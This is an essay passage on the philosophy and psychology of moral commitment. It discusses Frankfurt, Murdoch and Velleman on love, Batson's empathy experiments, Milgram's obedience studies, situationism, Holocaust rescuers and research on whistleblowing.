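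People can identify with terrible things. Frankfurt acknowledged in 1971 that second-order volitions need not be moral and can even be capricious. Bauman (2011), in *Integrity, Identity, and Why Moral Exemplars Do What Is Right*, discusses a member of the Mafia who refuses to inform on his associates. Bauman says that such a man has formal integrity, because his commitments are coherent and he is determined to carry them out, but lacks substantive integrity, which also requires that the commitments be morally sound. He could still resist a bribe in exactly the same way as an honest inspector.

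Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, defended the murder of the Jews in a 1943 speech to his generals. He also wanted his men to resist the temptation to enrich themselves, and told the generals that they had no right to take even a watch or a cigarette from the victims.

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett contrasted Himmler with Mark Twain's Huck. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery, but he has grown up believing that this is stealing from Jim's owner, so he decides to turn Jim in. As he sets off, Jim calls him the only white man who ever kept a promise to him. Then two armed men ask Huck whether his companion is white or black. He tries to tell the truth but can't, and says that Jim is white. Afterwards he feels guilty, but he thinks he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. So expected guilt does not seem to explain what he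 did.

Bennett argues that Huck's sympathy overcame his bad principles, whereas Himmler acted on his own bad principles despite whatever sympathy he had. Bennett concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies and sometimes revise them. This is good advice, but sympathy can also lead people astray, as in Herman's example of a person who helps an art thief.

Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On the raft, Huck has come to see that Jim hopes and worries much as he does. Arpaly thinks that Huck is responding to Jim's humanity, a good moral reason that he doesn't recognise as one. If so, he acts well against his own principles, and theories of identification are hard to apply to him. When calm, he would say he ought to return Jim, so Watson would have to treat his kindness rather like an addict's craving. Frankfurt's early account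 has a similar problem, because Huck seems to wish that his conscience had won. Frankfurt's later idea of volitional necessity fits better, since it allows that people may be unable to do what they think they should. It still doesn't fit exactly, because Huck is ashamed of his refusal, while Luther stood behind his.

Korsgaard argues that reflection rules out the worst identities. She thinks we need practical identities only because we are human beings who need reasons to act, so anyone who values an identity must also value humanity, in themselves and in others. G. A. Cohen replied, in the same book, with the example of a Mafioso who feels as bound by his code of strength and honour as other people feel by morality. Korsgaard accepted that his obligations are real in a sense, but said he would give up the code if he reflected far enough. Even if she is right, he may never reflect that far.

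Frankfurt is less hopeful. He says that people may discover that they have misunderstood what they care about, or that it conflicts with something they care about more. Once they have learned all they can about both, there is nothing left to correct. If two people still want incompatible things, they may have to keep apart or fight.

The psychologist Linda Skitka has studied a milder form of this problem by asking people how strongly their views on an issue reflect their core moral convictions. Nicholas Aramovich, Brad Lytle and Skitka (2012) found that people with a strong moral conviction against torture were less likely to give in to social pressure from a majority that supported it. But Skitka and colleagues (2005) found that people with stronger moral convictions about an issue sat further away from someone who disagreed with them. Groups that disagreed about a moral issue were also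 less friendly, and found it harder to agree even on a procedure for settling it. The strength of people's attitudes did not fully explain these effects. Similarly, some of the Palestinians and Israelis who refused to trade sacred values for money supported violence.

People with firm convictions can still change their minds. Virginia Durr, one of the people Colby and Damon interviewed, grew up in a segregationist family in Alabama. At college in the 1920s, she learned that she would have to eat at the same table as a Black student or leave. She stayed, mostly because she was enjoying herself, and worried about what her father would say. She took many more years to reject segregation. She then fought it for decades, and as a result she lost friends in Alabama and her husband's law practice lost clients.

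## Love and care as grounds of commitment

Frankfurt thinks that what we love makes some acts unthinkable for us. He uses "love" to mean a concern for the existence and good of something, which may be a person, a group, a tradition or a moral ideal, and not to mean romance or infatuation. The concern is disinterested, because the lover cares about the thing for its own sake, and particular, because no substitute would do. Nobody can start or stop loving just by deciding to.

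Suppose a woman with early dementia asks her nephew to use her savings to keep her in her own house for as long as possible, and he promises to. Two years later, he could move her into the cheapest care home and keep $20,000 a year. She no longer remembers the promise, and nobody else knows about it or checks the accounts.

If the nephew loves his aunt, believing that staying at home is good for her already gives him a reason to keep her there, and he can't help treating that reason as important. In Frankfurt's view, love doesn't have to involve any particular feeling, so the nephew may find her exhausting and still love her.

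Frankfurt adds that a lover benefits when the beloved does well and suffers when she comes to harm. The nephew could avoid that suffering more easily by moving her far away and not thinking about her, which counts against the explanation a sanction theorist might give, that he is only protecting himself.

### Seeing another person

The British philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) thought that the main obstacle to treating people well is fantasy. We picture others in ways that suit us, and we find it hard to grasp that they are as real as we are. For Murdoch, love is patient and just attention to another person's reality.

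The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* recounts her best-known example. A mother thinks that her son has married beneath him and that his wife is vulgar and juvenile, though she never lets it show. The daughter-in-law then moves away or dies. The mother suspects that she has been snobbish and jealous, so she reconsiders the younger woman and gradually comes to see her as refreshingly simple and delightfully youthful. Murdoch imagines that this new view is the truer one. Other people could not reward the change because they cannot observe it.

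The nephew might tell himself that moving his aunt would be harmless because she no longer knows where she is. If he pays attention, he may notice that she still finds her way around her own kitchen and panics in strange rooms. He would then stop believing this. But paying attention takes effort, because the more money he stands to gain, the more he will want to believe it.

*Love as a Moral Emotion* (Velleman, 1999) combines Murdoch's view with Kant's distinction between price and dignity. You can replace something that has a price with something of equal value, but people have dignity, which means they have no equivalent. Kant thought respect is an awareness of this worth that stops us from using people merely as means. Velleman thinks love is an awareness of the same worth, but that it also disarms our emotional defences against the other person, so that we really look at them and are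 quick to feel sympathy when they need help. He regards respect as the minimum response we owe to everybody and love as an optional maximum.

On this account, the nephew would be making a mistake if he weighed his aunt's welfare against $20,000. He would also find it hard to betray her comfortably, because people usually do so by avoiding thinking about the victim.

Frankfurt and Velleman disagree about whether love responds to something valuable. Frankfurt denies that anything is important in itself, so on his view an aunt matters to her nephew because he loves her. If he stopped loving her, he would lose the reasons that came from love. Velleman would say that her worth had not changed and that the nephew still owed her respect.

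### One thought too many

Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning, but not both. The philosopher Charles Fried had tried to show that saving the wife is not unfair to the stranger. Williams replied that the wife might hope her husband's only thought would be that she is his wife. If he also thinks that morality permits people to save their wives in such cases, Williams said, he has "one thought too many".

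Marcia Baron and other defenders of impartial morality reply that the husband need not think about permission, as long as he would have held back if saving her had been wrong. Daniel Callcut tests this reply by making the husband the ship's captain, who can save either his wife or a large group of passengers and has a duty to save the passengers. Callcut doubts that a man who deeply loves his wife could abandon her, and he isn't attracted to the idea that love extends only as far as morality permits.

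Some philosophers go further than Williams. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes Troy Jollimore's view that the husband should think of nothing but his wife's danger, much as McDowell thinks a moral requirement silences temptation. Raja Halwani objects that this "sounds terrible". Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, gives a good reason to agree with Halwani, which is that the husband ought to have a second thought if he could reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children.

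Velleman agrees that the man should save his wife rather than the stranger, but denies that love is the reason. By loving her, the man would see that she is irreplaceable, but the stranger is irreplaceable too. Velleman thinks he should save her because of their shared history and their commitments to each other. Callcut finds it implausible to leave love out of the husband's reasons, and I think most readers would agree. But a husband who fell out of love years ago would still have the reason Velleman gives for saving his wife.

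### Caring about what is right

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith extended Williams's complaint to morality in general. He distinguished two ways of wanting to do what is right. Someone with a *de re* desire wants to do particular things that happen to be right, such as being honest or looking after an aunt. Someone with a *de dicto* desire wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Carbonell points out that if someone with the second desire came to think it right to beat up homeless people, they would want to do that.

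Smith wanted to explain why good people's motives change when their moral judgments do. Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, gives the example of a lifelong libertarian voter whose friend persuades her that it is right to vote for the social democrats. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now want to vote for them. One explanation is that she has always wanted to do whatever is right, and now believes that means voting for a different party. Smith objects that all her other moral concerns would then derive from this one desire. Good people, he says, care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends. He calls caring only about doing what is right "a fetish or moral vice". He concludes that moral judgments must motivate rational people without help from such a desire.

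Lillehammer replies with cases in which direct concern fails. A woman who is tired of her husband meets somebody charming at a party. For the moment she doesn't care about her husband's feelings, but she thinks an affair would be wrong, and her standing wish to do right stops her. In another case, a father discovers that his son is a murderer and knows he will be executed if the father tells the police. The father tells them because he thinks it is right. It would be strange to demand that a good father also directly want to send his son to his death.

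A concern for rightness can also make people question what they already value. Aboodi argues in *Why Good People Reevaluate Underived Moral Beliefs?* that good people need this concern because they sometimes have to reconsider their most basic moral beliefs. Someone who cares only about the things she already values has less reason to ask whether she is mistaken about them. But the same concern can do harm when a person's moral beliefs are bad, as when it nearly made Huck Finn hand Jim over to slave-catchers.

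Smith is therefore right that something is wrong with a person who has no direct concern for others, but his argument doesn't show that it is a fault to be moved by duty as well. Carbonell thinks the two motives can work together. The nephew may look after his aunt for her own sake on most days, and on a day when she throws a plate at him, he may do it because he ought to.

### When leaving is easy

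Someone who helps only to stop feeling upset should be just as willing to walk away if that would also end the upset. Daniel Batson used this idea to test whether empathy produces real concern for others. By empathy he meant feelings such as sympathy and compassion for a person in need.

In an experiment by Batson and colleagues (1981), 44 female students watched what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was an actor, and the shocks were fake. After two rounds she seemed to be suffering, and she said a childhood accident had left her afraid of shocks. The experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place. Some observers knew they could leave if they refused, while others knew they would have to keep watching. To vary how much empathy the observers felt, Batson had led half of all the observers to believe that Elaine's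 values and interests were like their own.

| Elaine seemed | Agreed to swap when leaving was easy | Agreed to swap when leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike the observer | 18% | 64% |
| Like the observer | 91% | 82% |

When they could leave, most observers who felt little in common with Elaine did, while most of those who felt more in common with her stayed to help. Each group had only 11 people, so 18% is two students. But Miho Toi and Batson (1982) found a similar pattern with 84 students, who heard that a classmate had broken both legs and needed help with her coursework. When they could easily avoid her, 71% of those who had imagined her feelings offered to help, compared with 33% of those who had listened objectively. When she was going to be in their class, the figures were 81% and 76%.

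Empathy didn't always lead people to make a sacrifice. When Batson and colleagues described the shocks as clearly painful in a 1983 version of the experiment, even people who had mainly felt empathy tended to leave if they could.

Leaving the room also doesn't stop people from feeling guilty later, so they might help to avoid guilt. To test this, Batson and colleagues (1988) gave some participants an excuse by letting them see that most people before them had declined to help. Participants who had listened objectively volunteered much less often when they had this excuse, but those who had imagined the other person's feelings volunteered nearly as often with it as without it. In another of these studies, people who felt empathy were pleased when the victim's troubles ended, whether or not they had ended them themselves. This counts against the idea that they wanted to feel proud of helping.

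Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to cheer themselves up. They gave participants a placebo and told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so that helping could not improve it. These participants helped less, even when they felt empathy. In response, Batson and colleagues (1989) told some participants that they would soon watch a film that would cheer them up whether they helped or not. People who felt empathy still helped about as often, though someone who only wanted to feel better could have waited for the film.

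Cialdini and colleagues (1997) proposed that empathy makes people see part of themselves in the other person, so that helping is no longer selfless. They asked people how much they would help a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and how far they felt at one with that person. Once they accounted for this sense of oneness, empathy did little to predict how much people would help. Batson and colleagues (1997) objected that the participants had only been answering questions about imaginary situations. When they asked students to help a stranger who was presented as real, from their own university or a rival one, empathy increased helping in both cases, and a sense of oneness didn't explain the increase.

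The idea of merging is also a weaker objection than it sounds. An observer who literally thought she was Elaine would see no point in swapping places with her. If the observer only takes Elaine's interests as her own, she is doing what Frankfurt says all lovers do, which he does not consider selfish.

Batson's results count strongly against the theory that people help only to escape distress. They can't rule out every hidden reward, and they concern a few minutes of sympathy for a stranger, which is much less than love.

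### Favourites

The same sympathy can make people unfair. Batson and colleagues (1995) told participants about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness who was on a waiting list for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. Participants could move her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more. A third of those who had listened to her story objectively moved her up, compared with almost three quarters of those who had imagined how she felt.

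A manager who gives her son a job that another applicant deserves may have an equally loving motive. Velleman finds it bizarre that anyone could show love for their own children by having less compassion for others. He says his sympathy for his children's difficulties at school extends to their classmates. This may be true when the classmates are in view, but the participants who moved Sheri up the list knew nothing about the children they moved down it.

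Velleman accepts that we can love only a few people, because we don't see everyone's worth clearly and the people we love use up attention we might have given to others. Callcut doubts this explanation, since it seems possible to see someone clearly without loving them. Whatever limits our love, someone whose only reason to keep commitments was love would have no reason to return a deposit to heirs he had never met.

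Sympathy may also fail to grow with the number of people in need. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) found that people gave more than twice as much to one named, hungry girl as to an appeal with statistics about millions of hungry people. A larger replication by Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) found no such difference. The preference for a single victim is therefore uncertain, but sympathy still does not grow in proportion to the number of people in need.

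Love can also bind people to wrongdoers. The father in Lillehammer's example might find it unthinkable to report his son for murder, and Frankfurt's theory would explain his silence as well as it explains honesty in others. *The Amorality of Romantic Love* warns against inferring that an emotion is irrational because it is immoral. Similarly, the father's love for his son need not be a mistake. He would do wrong only if he let that love determine whether he told the police.

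### Loving justice

Frankfurt thinks people can love an ideal, so the father might love both justice and his son. He also thinks that morality describes a way of living together that inspires our love, and that we get angry at wrongdoers because they injure something we love. Guilt is the same anger directed at ourselves, which fits Butler's argument that such feelings depend on something we already care about.

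Loving justice isn't a fetish in Smith's sense, because he lists justice among the things that good people care about directly. The philosopher Susan Wolf makes a related distinction in a passage that Carbonell quotes. She thinks a concrete moral goal can be a suitable object of passion, but finds something odd about a passion for morality itself.

An ideal of justice covers strangers, and under it cheating a thousand people is at least as wrong as cheating one. It also gives the manager a reason to turn down her son. But somebody who misunderstands an ideal gets no reaction from it, whereas the aunt can show that she is frightened. Himmler's generals had an ideal too, so having one does not prevent atrocity. Murdoch criticised Kant for not telling us to respect "whole particular tangled-up historical individuals". People who love justice without looking at individuals may become cruel in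 its name.

Batson suggested combining sympathy with principles of justice, so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses. Someone who cared only about fairness might leave Sheri, a child waiting for treatment, where she was on the list and think no more about her. If they had also imagined what she was going through, they might still leave her there but try to raise the money to treat every child on the list sooner.

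## Character and situation: obedience, rescue and whistleblowing

If virtue, identification or love explains why one trustee sends the envelope, he should differ in some lasting way from the trustee who keeps the money. Around the year 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that psychologists had looked for lasting moral differences between people and found very little. Their argument, called situationism, runs roughly as follows:

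1. If virtues such as honesty and compassion explained most good conduct, people would behave consistently. Someone who was honest in one situation would usually be honest in others, including difficult ones.
2. People are not this consistent. Small changes in a situation alter what most of them do.
3. So virtues explain little of most people's conduct.

Harman suggested that there may be no such thing as character. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, more cautiously accepts that people have "local" traits, which appear reliably in one narrow kind of situation. A woman might always help a stranger pick up dropped papers if she has just found a coin in a phone booth, and never otherwise. The example comes from a 1972 experiment in which 14 of 16 people who found a dime helped, compared with one of 25 who found none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical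 Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) mentions problems replicating this result, so the argument has to rely on other evidence.

### Cheating at school and cheating at games

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children could copy from an answer key, peek during a party game or pocket coins from a puzzle box. Those who cheated in one situation were only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The average correlation between tests was about 0.23, so about 57% of the children in the more honest half on one test would be in the more honest half on another.

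The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that single acts are a poor measure of anybody, much as one exam question is a poor measure of a pupil. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, then the total scores from two separate sets of k tests have a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.23 and ten tests in each set, the correlation between children's average scores on the two sets is 0.75. About 77% of the children in the more honest half on the first ten tests would also be in the more honest half on the other ten. So these weak correlations between individual tests are compatible with large differences in how honest children are overall. But the trustee has only one deposit, and even if we knew his average over twenty temptations, we could not predict with much confidence what he will do with it.

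Adults also seem more consistent when the temptations are similar. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2025), in *Cheat, cheat, repeat*, gave 1,916 people three chances to cheat, up to three years apart. They varied the task, the size of the reward, and whether people could gain money or avoid tedious work. In most cases, people who cheated once tended to cheat again. Thielmann explains in the Max Planck Society's *Once a Liar, always a Liar?* that earlier researchers had compared very different situations. Doris could accept this result, since he accepts that people behave consistently in similar situations. Still, a disposition that lasts three years and applies both to gaining money and to avoiding tedious work is much broader than a habit of helping after finding a coin.

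### Late for a talk on the Good Samaritan

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) studied 40 students training for the ministry at Princeton, who might be expected to show compassion. They asked each student to prepare a short talk and walk to another building to record it. Some were to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a wounded stranger after two religious men have passed him by, and the rest about careers. Before the students left, an assistant told some that they had plenty of time, others to go straight over, and others that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

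Among the unhurried students, 63% helped, compared with 45% of the middle group and 10% of the late ones (one student out of ten). Several students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man. Of those preparing to talk about the parable, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those talking about careers. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 40 people could easily miss a real effect of that size.

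Some of the late students said afterwards that they hadn't realised, as they passed, that the man might need help. Hurry seems to have affected what they saw, and Doris uses this against philosophers such as McDowell, who think virtue is mainly a way of seeing what matters. Other students had noticed the man, and arrived looking anxious. They should have stopped, but that would have meant breaking a small commitment to someone who was waiting for them, and Darley and Batson think "conflict, rather than callousness" may explain why they kept going.

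### Milgram's variations

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s are the situationists' most famous evidence. He told volunteers they were helping with research on learning, and told them to give a man in the next room an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage by 15 each time, up to 450. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the standard version he demanded to be let out at 150 volts, was screaming by 270 and later fell silent. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter used four set phrases, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on."

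Twenty-six of the 40 volunteers (65%) went to 450 volts. People who had only heard the experiment described thought they would stop at about 150 volts on average, and none expected to go beyond 300. Doris reports that they predicted at most 1% or 2% of others would go to 450.

Milgram then changed one thing at a time:

| Version | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard | 65% |
| Volunteer had to hold the man's hand on a shock plate | 30% |
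| Experimenter gave orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Two fellow volunteers refused to go on | 10% |
| Volunteer chose the voltage | 3% |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 0% |
| Somebody else gave the shocks while the volunteer did a minor task | 93% |

In Milgram's obedience experiments, hardly any volunteers used the highest voltage when they could choose the level, so few of them seem to have wanted to hurt the man they thought they were shocking. In another version, the volunteer sat beside two actors posing as fellow volunteers. One actor stopped at 150 volts and moved to another part of the room, and the other stopped at 210. The experimenter told the volunteer to continue alone, and 36 of 40 eventually refused. Most of those who refused said they would have stopped without the actors' example, but most volunteers in the standard version, who had no such example, obeyed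 to the end, which suggests that many were wrong.

The actors showed that people could refuse and that nothing terrible happened to those who did. They may also have made the volunteer ashamed to carry on in front of them. But the effect may depend on the details. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* describes a partial replication by Jerry Burger (2009), who stopped the experiment shortly after the 150-volt protest for ethical reasons. In his version, 70% of people were ready to go beyond that point, compared with 63% of those who had watched one person refuse at 90 volts. Seeing a single early refusal, before the man had asked to leave, apparently did little to encourage people to stop.

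The chapter *Character and Consistency* in Doris's 2002 book *Lack of Character* gives a useful rule for judging individuals from results like these. An act is good evidence of a trait only if the situation makes the act difficult enough that many people don't do it. By this rule, refusing after two colleagues have refused is weak evidence about a person's character, because nine in ten people did so. Refusing when somebody else is giving the shocks is much stronger evidence, because only three of 40 did.

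### The people who stopped

Some of the people who refused did so calmly. Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician who had grown up in Nazi Germany, stopped at 210 volts and told the experimenter that she did not want to be responsible for hurting the man. She said afterwards that perhaps she had seen too much pain. Jan Rensaleer, an engineer who had lived through the German occupation of the Netherlands, stopped at 255 volts. When the experimenter told him he had no other choice, he answered that he did. He blamed himself for going that far. Milgram suspected that their wartime experience mattered, but two cases are too few to show that it did.

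In the recordings, obedience looks less complete than the percentages suggest. According to the British Psychological Society, the sociologist Matthew Hollander transcribed the sessions of 117 volunteers and studied how they resisted, whether or not they finally stopped. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side' may actually show how to keep it at bay* lists their methods, including silence, sighs, uneasy laughter, talking to the learner, questioning the experimenter and openly trying to stop. Many people who obeyed also objected, so refusing took more than disapproval. Burger's replication supports this, since people who scored high on a measure of sympathy hesitated earlier but were no more likely to refuse.

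Others may have doubted that anything bad was happening. Gina Perry and colleagues found that volunteers' responses varied with how far they believed the experiment was real. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded right after the sessions, in which most obedient volunteers said they had thought the man was not really being harmed. If that is true, many of them never faced the choice that Milgram thought he had given them. But volunteers who did believe they had hurt him would have had an obvious motive to deny it. Another interpretation, in The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study*, is that many were "engaged followers" who believed in the research and were proud to have contributed.

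David Kaposi and David Sumeghy have since checked 136 recordings to see whether volunteers followed the whole procedure, which included reading out the questions properly. Petrova (2026) reports in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* that seemingly obedient people broke the rules most of the time. They kept pressing the switches, but they were no longer running a proper learning experiment. This is hard to reconcile with pride in the science, and it looks more like they were trying to get to the end.

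Robbins adds in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* that everyone who was told they had no choice stopped. The experimenter said this only to people who had already resisted three milder prompts. They may have been about to stop anyway, so the result doesn't show that direct orders don't work.

### Rare virtue and mixed character

The most common reply to the situationists is that virtue is rare. Aristotle thought that most people avoid wrongdoing from fear of punishment, so he would not have expected 40 volunteers from Connecticut to be virtuous. Doris answers that virtue ethics then loses much of its appeal, since it was supposed to describe a condition that people with a decent upbringing could reach. His objection is fair if virtue is meant to explain how most people behave, but it matters much less for explaining why some people keep commitments that others break, because a rare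 trait could be what distinguishes them.

Another reply is that Harman and Doris looked for the wrong kind of consistency. For Aristotle, a virtuous person needs practical wisdom, the ability to work out what a situation calls for, and different situations call for different acts. Rachana Kamtekar argues that someone can look inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know her aims and values. Similarly, psychologists at a children's summer camp found that children had stable patterns of aggression that an overall score would hide. One child might lash out when other children teased him but stay calm when an adult warned him, and another might do the reverse.

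Practical wisdom is a plausible defence for some of the late seminarians, who had to choose between two people relying on them, but a poor one for someone who gives 450 volts to a man who has stopped answering. One could say that the person's obedience or trust outweighed their compassion, but compassion that gives way to an experimenter's orders is not a virtue as Aristotle described it.

Miller (2023) thinks philosophers should give up sorting people into Aristotle's four conditions, because most people have what he calls mixed character, meaning lasting dispositions that are too good to be vices but not good enough to be virtues. *Review of "Moral Character"* (2014) gives one of his examples. People who feel guilty about breaking a camera are more likely, soon afterwards, to help a stranger who has dropped some candy. If they help in order to feel better, a sanction account describes them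 well, even though their tendency to help is real and fairly stable.

Miller's view fits most of the evidence, including the students in Zurich who lied about a die roll but did not claim the full amount. It is less informative about exceptional people, since a few truly virtuous people could exist alongside a majority of mixed character.

Doris's practical advice is useful whichever theory is right. He says a married person should decline a flirtatious colleague's invitation to dinner while their spouse is away, instead of relying on their character to keep them faithful once they have been drinking. Similarly, a trustee could tell the heirs about the deposit on the first day, before he loses his job. Knowing your own weakness well enough to do this is arguably part of practical wisdom, so the advice doesn't seem to count against Aristotle.

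### People who hid Jews from the Nazis

People who hid Jews in Nazi Europe risked far more than volunteers in a laboratory, who can leave and go home. In occupied Poland, the German penalty for helping Jews was death, sometimes for the whole household. Samuel Oliner was a boy when the Nazis murdered his family in Poland, and a Christian peasant woman helped him survive by teaching him to pass as a Catholic. He became a sociologist in California and, with his wife, Pearl Oliner, led the largest study of rescuers. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), they and their colleagues interviewed 406 rescuers, 126 people of similar age, education and background who had not rescued anyone, and 150 survivors.

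The Oliners asked what first moved each rescuer to act. For 52%, it was mainly the expectations of a group they respected, such as a church, a family or a resistance network. Most rescuers were therefore probably less solitary than the heroes philosophers tend to imagine. Another 37% were moved by empathy with somebody in danger, and 11% by a principle such as justice.

About four in ten rescuers said their parents had taught them that moral duties apply to everybody, compared with roughly one in seven non-rescuers. Rescuers also recalled less physical punishment and more explaining, the kind of parenting Hoffman expected to produce a conscience. Religious belief made little difference, as it had among the seminarians. But the interviews took place about forty years after the war, and rescuers may well have remembered the kind things their parents said better than non-rescuers with similar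 parents did, because the rescue gave them a reason to look back on them.

Two thirds of the rescuers first helped after somebody asked them to. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish (2000) reanalysed the Oliners' interviews and found that being asked greatly increased the chance that a person would help, even after allowing for differences in personality and circumstances. Nearly everyone in the data who was asked had agreed, but the Oliners deliberately interviewed far more rescuers than non-rescuers, so this figure doesn't show how often people in general agreed.

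Suppose that one person in 200 became a rescuer, and that one non-rescuer in ten was asked to help. Among 20,000 people there would be 100 rescuers, 67 of whom had been asked, and 19,900 non-rescuers, 1,990 of whom had been asked. Only about 3% of the people who were asked would then have helped, compared with about 0.2% of those who were not. Being asked could therefore matter a great deal even though most people who were asked refused.

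Requests for help also weren't random. Somebody on the run had to guess who would not betray them, and a wrong guess could be fatal. Varese and Yaish could adjust only for traits that the interviewers had measured, and a fugitive may have relied on something else, such as a person's face or what others said about them. This supports Frank's theory that others can recognise honest people, but here being recognised brought those people a risk of death rather than profit.

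Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, had recognized most of the rescuers in the Oliners' study. It normally relies on survivors' testimony and excludes people who helped for payment. The study therefore largely misses rescuers who died along with the people they hid. It also can't show that rewards never led anyone to hide Jews, because the Oliners' definition of a rescuer excludes people whose motive was money.

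Nechama Tec, a sociologist who had survived the war in Poland by passing as a Christian, studied paid helpers. She found that they often treated the people they hid badly, and some made them leave when the money ran out, as one would expect if they were helping only for the money. The unpaid rescuers in her research tended to be independent people with a long history of helping others, often in ways they considered ordinary.

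### "What else could I do?"

The political scientist Kristen Monroe interviewed rescuers at length and compared them with philanthropists, people who had won medals for heroism, and entrepreneurs. In *The Heart of Altruism* (1996), she reports that the rescuers mostly denied having made a decision. They asked her what else they could have done. Monroe concluded that they saw themselves and the people they rescued as part of one humanity, and so could take only one option seriously.

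Irene Gut Opdyke, whom Monroe interviewed for a later book, was a young Polish woman working as housekeeper to a German major. She hid twelve Jews in the cellar of his villa. When he discovered them, he agreed to keep quiet if she became his mistress, and she did. Her conduct is very hard to explain by external sanctions, since she could expect no payment, and the danger and then the sacrifice kept growing.

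Continuing to hide people after the first night is ambiguous evidence of moral commitment, because fear could keep a rescuer going as well as tempt him to stop. A farmer who turned out a family after six months would still have been in danger, since the Germans might catch them and force them to say where they had been. The best evidence against fear as the motive comes from people who took in somebody new when they already knew the penalty.

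Guilt is harder to rule out as a motive, and some rescuers did say they could not have lived with themselves if they had refused. But rescuers with children put them in danger too, and presumably would have felt terrible if the Germans had killed them. Expected guilt alone could explain their choice only if they expected to feel even worse about turning away a stranger. It seems more plausible that these parents thought they owed the stranger something, though it is hard to understand how they weighed that against what they owed their children.

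The rescuers' accounts to Monroe sound much like Frankfurt's volitional necessity, in which caring about something makes betraying it unthinkable, and also like McDowell's silencing. But Monroe heard something similar from bystanders, who asked what they could have done, alone against the Nazis. Both groups described themselves as having had no choice. Their words show how they see the past, and both have reasons to see it as inevitable, since a rescuer may be modest and a bystander may be excusing himself.

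Bystanders usually said that they lacked the power to help, while rescuers said that they could not refuse. Many non-rescuers in the Oliners' sample seem to have had the same spare rooms and opportunities as rescuers. If so, their helplessness came partly from how they saw the situation. This supports Murdoch's idea that people differ most in what they notice before they choose, but we can't tell from this whether rescuers saw more clearly beforehand or came to describe it that way later.

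About half of the Oliners' rescuers may have acted for less noble reasons. A woman who hid a child because her pastor expected it may have internalised her church's values, or she may have conformed to keep her place in the congregation, which Kelman called identification. If she was conforming, she might have stopped if the congregation had changed its mind. Either motive would have led her to save the child, and we can't tell from an interview or a medal which one she had.

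### Reporting an employer

Whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing by their own organisation, usually risk their careers and friendships. There are enough of them that researchers can study them before anyone has called them heroes.

Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) gave 149 students in Amsterdam a chance to blow the whistle. An experimenter described a plan to isolate people from all sights and sounds, which had made earlier participants panic. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic message persuading others to take part, then left the student in a room with forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee. About 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported him. When the researchers described the situation to another 138 students, only 4% thought they would write the message and 65% thought they would report him. Personality tests did not reliably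 distinguish those who obeyed from those who didn't, but because only 14 students reported the experimenter, the study could have detected only large differences.

People's statements about what they would do are also misleading in real workplaces. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all better predictors of whether people intended to report wrongdoing than of whether they did. In surveys of American federal employees, the most common reason for staying silent has been a belief that nothing would be done, ahead of fear of punishment. Many of these employees may have been willing to make a sacrifice if they had thought reporting would achieve something.

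Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young (2013) found that people who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report others, and that writing a short essay in praise of fairness made people more willing to do so. Someone who stays silent out of loyalty may therefore be keeping one commitment by breaking another, as the father in Lillehammer's example would if he protected his son.

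Retaliation against whistleblowers can be severe, but estimates of how common it is depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe (1999) found that about two thirds of the whistleblowers they studied had lost their jobs or been forced to retire. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Only about a third of federal employees who thought their employer had identified them as the source of a report described threats or reprisals. Newspapers and researchers rarely hear about minor complaints that managers quietly resolve, so the most alarming figures probably describe the worst cases.

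Money affects whether people report fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of what it recovers, and this applies to much of health care. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of health-care frauds, compared with 14% of frauds in other industries, as Becker would have predicted. The industries differ in other ways, though, and the reward may help people who already want to speak up but can't afford to lose their salary. Still, we shouldn't assume that everyone who reports a fraud would have done so without a reward.

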